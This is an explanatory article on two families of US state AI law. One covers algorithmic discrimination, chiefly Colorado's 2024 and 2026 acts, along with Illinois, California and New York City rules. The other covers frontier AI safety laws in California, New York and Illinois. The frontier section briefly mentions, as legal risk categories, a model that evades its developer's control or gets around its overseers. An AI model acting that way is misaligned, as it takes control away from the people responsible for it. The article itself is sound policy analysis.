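# Separate US State Laws on Algorithmic Discrimination and Frontier AI Safety

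## How US states came to have two kinds of AI law

Among the many US state laws on artificial intelligence (AI), two groups deal with serious harm. Laws on algorithmic discrimination address automated tools that disadvantage people applying for a job, a loan, a home or a public benefit because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. Laws on frontier AI safety address the risk that one of the most powerful general-purpose models, known as frontier models, contributes to a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. Colorado passed the best-known discrimination law, and California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier laws. Congress has passed no general law on either subject.

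### One case of each harm

An employer might receive a thousand applications, buy software to score them, and have recruiters read only the top fifty. If the vendor trained the software on the employer's past choices, the scores can repeat past managers' preferences for certain applicants. A school, home address or career gap may stand in for race or sex. This can happen without anyone at either company intending it, and rejected applicants don't see how they were scored.

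When Colorado's governor signed the state's current AI law, Senate President James Coleman described facing discrimination from an employer, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). He had applied for a job and heard nothing, then applied two weeks later "as James, not Rashad" and got it. His point was that software should not discriminate as that employer did. Consumer advocates had already told The Colorado Sun (2024) about algorithmic bias in background checks, resume screening and car insurance premiums.

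Frontier laws address a different case, in which someone wants to make a nerve agent or shut down a city's water supply but lacks the training. A sufficiently capable model could supply the missing steps or, if it can operate other software, carry out part of the attack itself. The victims need not have applied for anything or even heard of the company that built the model. Backers of California's SB 1047, the first bill on this subject, warned in 2024 about weapons of mass destruction and dangerous cyber capabilities (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025, *The State of State AI Law*). Supporters of frontier laws therefore point mostly to events they want to prevent, while supporters of discrimination laws point to harm that people have already suffered.

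### Developers and deployers

State lawmakers assign duties by role. A developer builds an AI system or model, and a deployer uses it on people. In the hiring case, the software vendor is the developer and the employer is the deployer. According to a National Law Review article on Colorado's 2024 bill, employers may not be developers but will almost certainly be deployers.

The distinction between developers and deployers matters because each knows things the other does not. Rice, Francis and Lamont explain in *U.S. State AI Legislation* (2024), a survey for the policy organization Future of Privacy Forum, that a developer chooses the system's purpose, data and tests, but often cannot see what happens once a customer installs it. The deployer sees the applicants and the results, but may not know how the developer trained the system unless it is told. A law that bound only one of them would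 put some duties on a company that could not perform them.

A company can be both a developer and a deployer, and the boundary depends on the wording of each statute. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the state's current law, a company that builds a decision tool only for its own use does not count as a developer, though it still has a deployer's duties. A company that substantially modifies a general tool so that it influences decisions about jobs or housing does become a developer. The frontier laws rarely use the deployer category. They place duties on frontier developers, usually defined as companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, and the main duties often apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue.

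### What a state can do, and what Congress can undo

State legislatures can pass these laws without permission from Congress because states have a general power to protect people within their borders. They have long used that power for consumer protection, employment and insurance. Lawmakers can require companies that do business in the state to keep records, publish documents, notify residents or report incidents, and they can authorize the state's attorney general to take action against companies that don't comply. In Colorado, a violation of the current act counts as a deceptive trade practice, according to the official bill summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). In California, the attorney general's office can seek civil penalties from frontier developers, according to the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB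 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

A state's law applies to a company roughly as far as the company does business there, but its practical effect can extend further because developers seldom build a separate model for each state. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concluded in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) that California, New York and Illinois have together set a de facto national standard, because their frontier laws are largely alike and developers will operate in all three. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden described the Illinois law as an addition to a patchwork. Both descriptions can be right for now, but the national standard will last only as long as the states keep their laws similar, and Illinois has already added a duty that the other two lack.

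Congress can override all of these state laws through preemption, because federal law prevails over conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute, or a court can infer preemption where a state law conflicts with a federal scheme. Preemption can also be partial. In AP's *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026), Saurabh Vishnubhakat, a law professor at Yeshiva University, said one White House proposal "could knock out parts of Texas's AI code while leaving some parts standing". Under floor preemption, Congress would override weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force.

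People who disagree about whether Congress should preempt state AI laws largely agree that the decision belongs to Congress. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute and spoke well of the White House proposal, said so in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group that has fought every federal attempt at preemption, takes the same position. In the summer of 2025 the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, but the order did not itself repeal any of them. As of late November 2026, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency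 Can Erase State AI* (2026) listed that order, a White House framework and a proposed agency statement, but no statute.

A House discussion draft of June 2026 would have let states go on regulating how people use AI systems but barred them for three years from regulating how companies build them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). That division is close to the one between the two families of state law, since frontier statutes govern building and discrimination statutes mostly govern use. The draft's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, has since moved toward a federal minimum that states could exceed in a successor bill, the FRONTIER Act. She may advance it without her Republican partner, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Democrats take control of both chambers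 in January 2027.

### The sequence, 2024 to 2026

| Date | State | Measure | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | Colorado | SB 24-205 | Algorithmic discrimination | Governor signed it; it never took effect |
| September 2024 | California | SB 1047 | Frontier AI safety | Governor vetoed it |
| September 29, 2025 | California | SB 53 | Frontier AI safety | Governor signed it |
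| December 19, 2025 | New York | RAISE Act | Frontier AI safety | Governor signed it |
| May 14, 2026 | Colorado | SB 26-189 | Automated decisions about individuals | Governor signed it, replacing SB 24-205 |
| July 6, 2026 | Illinois | SB 315 | Frontier AI safety | Governor signed it |

Colorado acted first, with a bill requiring developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Its sponsor, Senate majority leader Robert Rodriguez, drew on a Connecticut bill that failed the same year, reportedly after a veto threat from that state's governor. The Colorado bill went from introduction to final passage in four weeks, with a 41–22 vote in the House. Governor Jared Polis signed it but sent lawmakers a letter about his reservations, chiefly that state-by-state rules could hold back innovation and competition. The duties would not begin until February 1, 2026,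 which he told reporters left time for improvements, according to The Colorado Sun.

California's legislature considered both subjects that summer, in separate bills. AB 2930 dealt with automated tools used in consequential decisions, those that materially affect access to jobs, housing, credit and the like. SB 1047, by Senator Scott Wiener, dealt with frontier models. It would have made developers liable for certain extreme harms, required them to be able to shut a model down completely, and made cloud providers monitor customers who train AI. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of academics to study the question instead. After they reported in 2025, Wiener rebuilt a different bill, SB 53, around published safety plans, incident reports and whistleblower protections. Phillips-Robins and Singer attribute the wider turn from liability to transparency partly to the fight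 over SB 1047. Newsom signed SB 53 that September, and his office presented it as filling a gap left by the federal government.

New York followed more slowly. The legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated changes with its sponsors. She signed it about a week after Trump's order against state AI laws (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). The agreed changes were not yet in the enacted text when the law firm Morrison Foerster wrote *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*, so descriptions of the June 2025 bill are a poor guide to the law.

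Colorado's act, meanwhile, never took effect. Attempts to amend it failed during 2025, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), and its start date was pushed back to June 30, 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and the US Justice Department then challenged the act in court, and on April 27, 2026 a federal court issued a temporary restraining order against enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). Four days later Rodriguez introduced a replacement. He said of his earlier attempt that he had been "maybe a little bit ahead of my time". The new bill passed the Senate 34–1 and the House 57–6, far wider margins than in 2024, and Polis signed it within two weeks of its introduction. In place of the general duty of care, it gives people notice, a chance to correct their data and a human review of adverse decisions.

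SB 26-189 is now the Colorado statute to compare with the frontier laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act. Accounts of state AI law still commonly set those two laws beside SB 24-205, usually called the Colorado AI Act, as the leading examples of the two approaches, but SB 26-189 replaced that act before any developer or deployer had to comply with it. Official records make the mistake easy. The legislature's page for the earlier bill, Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives May 17, 2024 as its effective date, although every duty on companies had a later start. The replacement is also in the same place in the state code, so an old citation to section 6-1-1701 now leads to a different law. The duties in SB 26-189 begin only on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays them, as Davis Wright Tremaine cautioned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced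 by Narrower Statute* (2026).

Illinois came last with SB 315, which follows the California and New York laws and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) reports that Governor JB Pritzker complained at the signing that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation. Illinois had already passed HB 3773, a 2024 measure on AI in employment, so it now has both kinds of law, in separate statutes passed two years apart.

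### The single-framework alternative and four claims

A legislature could instead adopt a single framework that covers discrimination and catastrophic harm under common definitions, duties and enforcement. The European Union's AI Act is a binding framework of this kind, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is a voluntary one. An omnibus bill that covers several AI topics is not necessarily a single framework, because it can still set separate rules for each topic.

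The debate over whether states should keep the two subjects apart centers on four claims. Defenders of separate laws say that separation prevents crowding out, in which one risk takes the attention, legislative time, money or enforcement that the other needs. Critics say that it leaves gaps, because some harms are neither a biased decision about an individual nor a catastrophe. They also say that companies subject to both laws must document, assess and report on their systems twice. The fourth claim is that separate bills divide supporters of AI regulation, with civil rights groups campaigning for one and AI safety groups for the other, which leaves each side weaker against opponents of both.

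## State laws on algorithmic discrimination

Newer laws on AI build on civil rights law, which barred employers, landlords and lenders from discriminating long before any state passed a law about AI. Colorado's 2024 act would have made companies look for bias in their own systems. The 2026 law that replaced it gives people rights when an automated system contributes to a decision against them. Illinois amended its civil rights statute to cover AI in employment. California did something similar by regulation and added privacy rules, and New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring tools.

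### What the statutes define

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) defined algorithmic discrimination as any condition in which using an AI system resulted in "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavored people because of a protected trait. The traits included race, sex, age, disability, religion and national origin, and less familiar ones such as limited proficiency in English and reproductive health.

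"Treatment" and "impact" correspond to two theories in American discrimination law. Disparate treatment is intentional, as when an employer tells its vendor to score women lower or picks a criterion because it will screen them out. Disparate impact does not require intent. For example, if a resume scorer passes 60 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women, women pass at half the men's rate, below the four-fifths ratio that federal agencies have long used as a rule of thumb for suspecting disparate impact. The employer can still defend the tool by showing that the scores are job-related and necessary to the business, and the women can respond that another method would work as well with a smaller gap. Concerns about AI are mostly about disparate impact, because a model can pick up bias from past decisions without anyone intending it.

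Colorado's definition covered only "unlawful" unequal outcomes, so a gap that existing law allowed, such as one an employer could justify, would not have counted. Lawmakers also excluded testing a system to find bias and using it to widen a pool of applicants in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. Companies might otherwise have avoided both practices for fear of liability.

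The main duties in both Colorado acts apply only to consequential decisions. The 2024 act defined these as decisions with a "material legal or similarly significant effect" on whether a Colorado resident got one of eight things, or on what terms: education, employment, financial services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. The 2026 act drops legal services and limits housing to leasing or buying a residence in Colorado. It also excludes advertising, search, fraud prevention and routine scheduling, as well as general-purpose chat tools whose usage policies forbid using them for such decisions. Government benefits remain on the list, but the state's Department of Law wrote in October that the act does not bind state and local governments, according to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026).

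The 2026 act regulates automated decision-making technology (ADMT). The term covers any technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score, ranking or recommendation, that someone uses to make, guide or assist a decision about an individual. The technology does not have to be AI. A simple points formula for rating tenants could qualify, but spreadsheets that need human analysis and use no machine learning do not.

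### Colorado's 2024 act, duty by duty

Nearly all of the 2024 act applied only to "high-risk" systems, which it defined as AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. The definition did not depend on catastrophic risk. The one duty that also covered other AI systems was to tell people when they were dealing with one, such as a chatbot, unless that was obvious.

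Developers and deployers of these systems had to use reasonable care, the standard in negligence law, to protect people from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A biased result alone would not have proved a violation, but a company could have violated the act without intending to discriminate. To make this vague standard more predictable, the legislature added a rebuttable presumption. If a company had carried out the specific duties that made up most of the act and followed any rules from the attorney general, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise.

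A developer had to tell its customers the system's purpose and known limits, how it had tested for algorithmic discrimination, and what it had done to reduce it. It also had to give them a summary of the training data and post a public summary of its high-risk systems.

Deployers had more obligations. Each needed a regularly updated risk management program, with a written policy setting out the principles, procedures and staff it would use to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination. The program had to be reasonable given the company's size, the sensitivity of its data, and either the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, ISO/IEC 42001 (an international standard for managing AI) or an equivalent.

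Each deployer also had to complete an impact assessment of every high-risk system, repeat it at least once a year, and redo it within 90 days after a substantial modification became available. The assessment had to describe the system's purpose and data, analyze whether it posed a foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination, and record any steps the deployer had taken in response. The legislature prescribed no statistical test, so two lenders using the same model could have chosen different measures of fairness and reached different conclusions, and both might have complied. Companies with fewer than 50 employees could skip the program and the assessments if they did not train the system on their own data and met other conditions, but they still had to use reasonable care.

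A deployer that discovered its system had caused algorithmic discrimination had 90 days to notify the attorney general. A developer had 90 days to notify the attorney general and its known customers after finding the problem in its own testing or receiving a credible report of it from a deployer. Because companies had to report only the problems they learned of, they had a reason not to look too closely. The annual reviews and the defense for companies that found and fixed their own violations worked against that incentive.

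That defense was narrower than a safe harbor for firms that follow the NIST framework, which is what lawyers often call it, as in National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026). A company had to have discovered and cured the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to show that it otherwise complied with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with an equivalent framework. A lender that had adopted the NIST framework but learned of its model's bias from the attorney general's complaint would have had no defense. The defense applied only to cases that the attorney general brought under the act, so it would not have helped in a private discrimination suit.

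A deployer had to tell people in advance that it was using the system in a decision about them. After an adverse decision, it had to give the main reasons, let the person correct wrong data and allow an appeal. People could not sue under the act or demand to see the impact assessment. The attorney general could demand the assessment, but it would have been exempt from disclosure under the state's open records law.

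### How SB 26-189 changed it

Governor Polis had warned of "a complex compliance regime" in his signing statement, as Colorado Politics' *Advocates say delay of Colorado AI regulations offers breathing room* (2025) reported. A task force that included the American Civil Liberties Union, the attorney general's office and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce failed to agree on changes. After a second failure to agree, in the special session of August 2025, Senator Rodriguez reduced his bill to a delay of the AI regulations.

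The 2026 act removed most of what companies had objected to. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* (2026), it omits the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the impact assessments, among other things. The phrase "algorithmic discrimination" does not appear in the new text. A company that gives the required notices and honors the required requests can now use a biased scoring tool without violating SB 26-189, although it may still be violating older discrimination law.

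A deployer's duties begin when an automated output "materially influences" a consequential decision. To meet this test, the output must be more than a trivial factor in the decision and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending people. The 2024 test was easier to meet in one respect, because an output only had to be capable of altering the outcome.

It is hard to tell whether a tool influenced a decision when the person saw its score and reached the same conclusion. A recruiter can say that she would have rejected the applicant anyway, and no one can easily check. The attorney general's August proposal offered two possible standards for deciding when an output counts as more than trivial, and both included a rebuttable presumption for such cases, according to Mondaq's *Colorado Releases Proposed Rules For Its AI And Chatbot Safety Laws* (2026). Under the October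 draft, if the decision-maker saw a score or ranking and the decision matched it, the employer would have to prove that the tool had not materially influenced the result. National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026) gives the example of a promotion tool, where the employer would have to prove this even if the manager interviewed every candidate and read every file. Some speakers at the October hearing wanted the test to depend on whether the person had actually relied on the tool, while others supported the presumption, according to Legal 500's *Colorado ADMT Rulemaking Hearing Highlights Key Areas Of Debate* (2026). A reliance test would be fairer to careful reviewers, but the employer would hold the decisive evidence.

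**Notice and explanation.** A deployer must give clear notice of a covered tool before using it. A prominent link or posting near the point of application is enough, whereas the 2024 act generally required deployers to notify people directly. After an adverse outcome, such as a rejection or materially worse terms, the deployer has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in it, explain the person's rights, and say how to request more information. That information includes the tool's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the deployer used.

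Unlike the 2024 act, the statute doesn't expressly require deployers to give their reasons, but the attorney general's draft rules would restore that requirement. Proposed Rule 6.4 would require employers to state the principal reasons for an adverse outcome "with specificity", and a deployer that could not explain them accurately would not comply (National Law Review, *Colorado Unveils New Proposed Rules Implementing Revamped AI Act*, 2026). An employer that buys a scoring tool from a vendor who won't explain it would have trouble meeting that rule. The US Chamber of Commerce objected that several provisions of the October draft went beyond the statute (Crenshaw, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, 2026).

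**Correction and human review.** After an adverse outcome, a person can ask to correct factually wrong personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. They can also ask for a human to reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the relevant primary evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output.

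**Liability and contracts.** SB 26-189 creates no new right to sue. When someone sues under existing state discrimination law over a decision that an automated tool materially influenced, the act divides fault between the tool's developer and deployer according to their share of the blame. It also voids contract clauses that make one of them pay for the other's discriminatory acts. In Colorado, for example, a clause requiring an employer to cover discrimination judgments against its software vendor will no longer protect the vendor from its own share of the fault, unless the employer used the tool in a way the vendor had not intended and the vendor had supplied the required documentation. Both companies can still buy insurance. Holland & Knight (2026) advised clients to review their AI vendor contracts immediately.

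**Enforcement.** Only the attorney general can enforce the act's notice, correction and review duties. The act sets no penalty amount of its own and relies on the state's consumer protection law. The maximum fine is $20,000 per violation, according to the National Law Review article on the safe harbor. If the attorney general thinks a company can fix a violation, he must give it 60 days to do so before taking action, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. This requirement expires in 2030. For the 2026–27 budget year, the Colorado General Assembly gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the act, assuming the department would need an additional 0.4 of a full-time position.

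| Change | 2024 act (SB 24-205) | 2026 act (SB 26-189) |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | No equivalent |
| Dropped | Risk management program, impact assessments, yearly bias review | No equivalent |
| Dropped | Report to the attorney general within 90 days of discovering discrimination | No equivalent |
| Dropped | Defense for companies that cured a violation and followed recognized frameworks | No equivalent; most violators get 60 days to cure |
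| Dropped | Lighter duties for some deployers with fewer than 50 employees | Same duties at any size |
| Dropped | Telling people that they are dealing with an AI system | No equivalent in this act; a separate 2026 law requires it of chatbots |
| Kept, narrower | Developer documents, including bias testing | Developer documents on uses, training data and known limits |
| Kept, looser | Direct notice before the decision | A prominent public notice is enough |
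| Kept, changed | Main reasons for an adverse decision | Description of the decision and the tool's role within 30 days; draft rules add reasons |
| Kept | Correction of wrong personal data | Same, with scores and opinions excluded |
| Kept, changed | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |
| Kept | Enforcement by the attorney general alone | Same |
| Added | None | Division of fault between developer and deployer |
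| Added | None | Ban on clauses that shift liability for a company's own discrimination |
| Added | Attorney general may adopt rules | Attorney general must adopt rules by January 1, 2027 |

Insurers that comply with Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms count as complying with the act in their insurance business. Most of the act's duties do not apply to organizations covered by the federal health privacy law, except when those organizations make employment decisions.

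### Where the rules stand

Much of SB 26-189's practical effect depends on the attorney general's rules. He must adopt rules on notices after adverse outcomes and on correction and human review, and he may adopt others. His office took informal comments until July 13, 2026, filed proposed rules on August 11 and published a revised draft on October 6. Industry groups, consumer advocates and individuals testified at the October 26 hearing.

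The Department of Law adopted final rules on November 19, according to National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). The rules extend the act's coverage of financial services to loan servicing and debt collection, so a borrower may have rights when an algorithm contributes to the denial of a repayment plan as well as a loan. Under the rules, the factors that determine whether human review is commercially reasonable include the potential harm to the person, the cost, the technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that refuses a review on these grounds must support its refusal with specific evidence.

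As of November 27, the rules still needed a formal opinion from the attorney general and publication, and they become final 20 days after publication, according to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026). A court order in xAI's lawsuit also restricts when enforcement can begin. Businesses asked for more time than the January 1 start allows, and the department replied that it would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies came into compliance. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this promise is not binding and proposed a delay of at least twelve months after the final rules are published.

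### A rejected loan applicant under each act

Suppose a woman in Denver applies to an online lender for a $15,000 car loan. The lender's model scores applicants from 0 to 100, and the lender approves everyone who scores 60 or above. She scores 52. One of the inputs wrongly lists an account she paid off years ago as unpaid.

Under the 2024 act, the lender would have had to tell her directly, before the decision, that an AI system would be a substantial factor in it. After rejecting her, it would have had to give the main reasons, explain how much the system had contributed, and identify the type and source of the data. She could have corrected the record of the unpaid account and, if human review was technically feasible, appealed to a person. If she had applied to a bank, she might have had none of these rights, because the act exempted banks whose regulators already examined their AI under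 equivalent standards.

Under the 2026 act, the advance notice might be only a link on the application page. Within 30 days of the rejection, she would get a description of the decision and of the model's role. She could then ask for the model's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data. She could correct the unpaid account, though not the score of 52. If she asked for human review, the lender would have to provide it or show why it was not commercially reasonable, and the reviewer would have to look at evidence such as her payoff letter. The act has no general exemption for banks. Federal credit law already entitles her to the reasons for the rejection, and Colorado lets the lender use its federal notice to give them if that notice also meets the state's requirements. A rejected job applicant generally has no such federal right, so the draft rule on stating reasons would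 matter more to him.

The data could instead be correct, but the model could mark down applicants from certain neighborhoods where most residents are Latino, as she is. She would not have learned under either act how the model treated other applicants. Under the 2024 act, though, the lender would have had to analyze that risk in its impact assessment, review the system every year, and notify the attorney general if it discovered discrimination. The attorney general could then have acted without a complaint from her. Under the 2026 act, no one has to run that analysis. She can still sue under existing discrimination law, and the new act makes clear that she may hold the vendor liable as well as the lender, but she would have to uncover the pattern through litigation. The 2026 act therefore protects her about as well as the 2024 act against a wrong record, but much less well against a biased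 model.

### Illinois and California

Illinois amended its general civil rights statute, the Illinois Human Rights Act, through HB 3773, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The amendment bars employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating on the basis of a protected trait, even unintentionally, in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, discharge and similar decisions. It also bars them from using zip codes as a proxy for such a trait and requires them to tell workers and applicants when they use AI for these purposes. It requires no audit, impact assessment or human review, but a worker can bring a charge to the state's Department of Human Rights and can eventually sue, which neither Colorado act allowed for violations of its own duties. However, a worker who doesn't suspect discrimination is unlikely to bring a charge, and the amendment covers only employment.

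California has two sets of rules, from two agencies. The Civil Rights Council's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, apply the state's existing discrimination law to automated decision systems. They require employers to keep related records for four years. They also make an employer's anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant in a discrimination case, which gives employers a reason to test even though the regulations do not directly require it.

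California's privacy agency has adopted separate rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), and businesses must comply with them from January 1, 2027, when Colorado's act also takes effect. The rules give consumers notice before the technology is used, access to information about a decision and, with exceptions, a right to opt out. They apply only where the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a hiring tool can fall outside them if a recruiter seriously reviews each score. Colorado's act could still cover that tool, because it applies to technology that materially influences a decision. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, called the two states' thresholds vastly different and noted that California's rules reach only businesses covered by its privacy statute. Colorado's act also applies to some data that California exempts, according to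 Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Publishes Draft ADMT Regulations* (2026).

A separate 2026 California law deals with employers that let AI alone decide whether to fire someone. Newsom vetoed an earlier bill on automated decisions at work, SB 7, in October 2025.

### New York City's audits and what came of them

New York City's Local Law 144 is older than any of these, and researchers have studied how employers responded to it. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each group by dividing its selection rate by that of the group selected most often. In the resume example above, the ratio for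 women would be 30 percent divided by 60 percent, or 0.5. The audits cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, and Local Law 144 does not forbid employers to keep using a tool with a low ratio. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation.

The city's rules cover a tool only if its output is the sole factor in the decision, outweighs every other factor, or overrides a conclusion that a person reached on other grounds. An employer that also considers interviews and references can often conclude that the law does not apply to it.

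For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster, Vecchione and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. An outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit uses no covered tool, has decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or is ignoring its duties, so the missing documents do not prove that the other employers broke the law. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, the four-fifths threshold, and the researchers suggested that this may be because employers with poor results could avoid publishing them. *Auditing Work* (2024), by Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, drew on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and found that the law's unclear definitions had left auditors, vendors and employers to decide for themselves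 what it required.

Both studies cover roughly the law's first year. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, and the auditors had access to the department's files. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance. The auditors examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. When the auditors placed test calls about hiring tools to 311, the city's help line, operators misdirected three quarters of them.

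Relying on complaints works badly for a notice law, because a candidate who received no notice usually doesn't know that a tool was used. Colorado's attorney general can open cases without a complaint, but the 2026 act doesn't require companies to send him any information about their tools, and his office will have less than half of one new position to look for violations.

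## State laws on frontier AI safety

The frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois depend less on complaints than Colorado's act or New York City's hiring law. They require the companies that build the most powerful models to publish a safety plan, follow it, and report certain incidents to the state. Each large company writes its own plan, and the state can penalize the company for breaking it. None of the three laws sets a level of safety that a model must reach or requires a company to get a model approved before releasing it. New York and Illinois borrowed large parts of their texts word for word from California's SB 53.

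### Who is covered

*California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in the AGORA database of AI laws, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 116 days to do this. A foundation model learns from broad data, produces general output and adapts to many different tasks, so a system built only to design proteins would probably not count, however much computing power it used.

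The total includes fine-tuning and other later changes as well as the original training run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by training in stages. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer once it starts a run that it intends to take past the threshold, so it can have duties before it finishes a model. Illinois uses the same number with slightly different wording.

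The second threshold is revenue. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model, report critical safety incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large ones must also publish a safety plan and summarize their risk assessments. The civil penalties for breaking these duties apply only to large developers, so a start-up that trained a frontier model before earning much revenue would have to report incidents but would face no fine under these acts for failing to.

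Few companies meet both tests. When New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in 2025, MultiState named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, xAI and Meta as the developers it would cover, in *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research organization, has also estimated that the thresholds cover few developers. Its estimate relies on public guesses about training compute because companies seldom publish the figure. A guess that is wrong by a factor of two can put a developer on the wrong side of the threshold.

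California's lawmakers anticipated some of this and told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year and to consider whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Illinois may soon make it easier to count covered developers. From 2027, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency. The agency must publish a list of those that have filed, though the list won't include companies that wrongly believe they are exempt.

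### What counts as a catastrophic risk

The definition is practically the same in all three laws. It covers a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its use or release of one, will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident, and the model must have caused or contributed to it by one of three routes:

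- It gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The single-incident rule excludes harm that accumulates across separate incidents, so a thousand unrelated frauds costing $2 million each would not be a catastrophe under these laws, even though they total $2 billion. Falls in share prices do not count toward the $1 billion threshold. The laws also exclude lawful activity of the federal government, harm to which the model did not materially contribute, and information people could already find in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. Under the last exclusion, a model that repeats a chemistry textbook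 does not create a catastrophic risk, but one that corrects a failed synthesis might.

The second route does not apply when a person supervises the model throughout. If a criminal directs a model step by step through an attack on a power company that does $2 billion in damage, the attack counts only if it also involves one of the listed weapons or a loss of control. If the same criminal used the model's expert help to release a nerve agent, the attack would count despite the human direction. Lawmakers thus covered human misuse of a model fully for weapons of mass destruction but only in part for cyberattacks.

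### What developers must publish

The main document is the frontier AI framework, a large developer's written protocol for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It must cover ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model's capabilities have become dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, and how it reviews them before releasing the model or using it extensively inside the company. Other topics include outside evaluators, the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the risk that a model used internally will get around its overseers.

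SB 53 lets each developer decide what its safety framework contains. The act does not define which capabilities are too dangerous or which safeguards are sufficient, but a developer must comply with the framework it publishes. It must review the framework at least once a year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does not forbid changes that weaken the framework, so a developer can withdraw a commitment as long as it does so publicly.

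This arrangement gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that commits to a specific test before every release can break the law by skipping it, but a violation is much harder to prove if the developer committed only to "appropriate testing." New York's lawmakers addressed this with a small change of wording. The amended act published by the New York State Senate requires a developer's framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, whereas California's law requires it to describe only how the developer "approaches" each one.

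Developers must also publish a transparency report by the day they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. For smaller frontier developers, this is a short document giving the release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Companies can put the required information in a system card or model card, a technical description that many already release with each model. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the official name of SB 315, the summaries must also be machine-readable.

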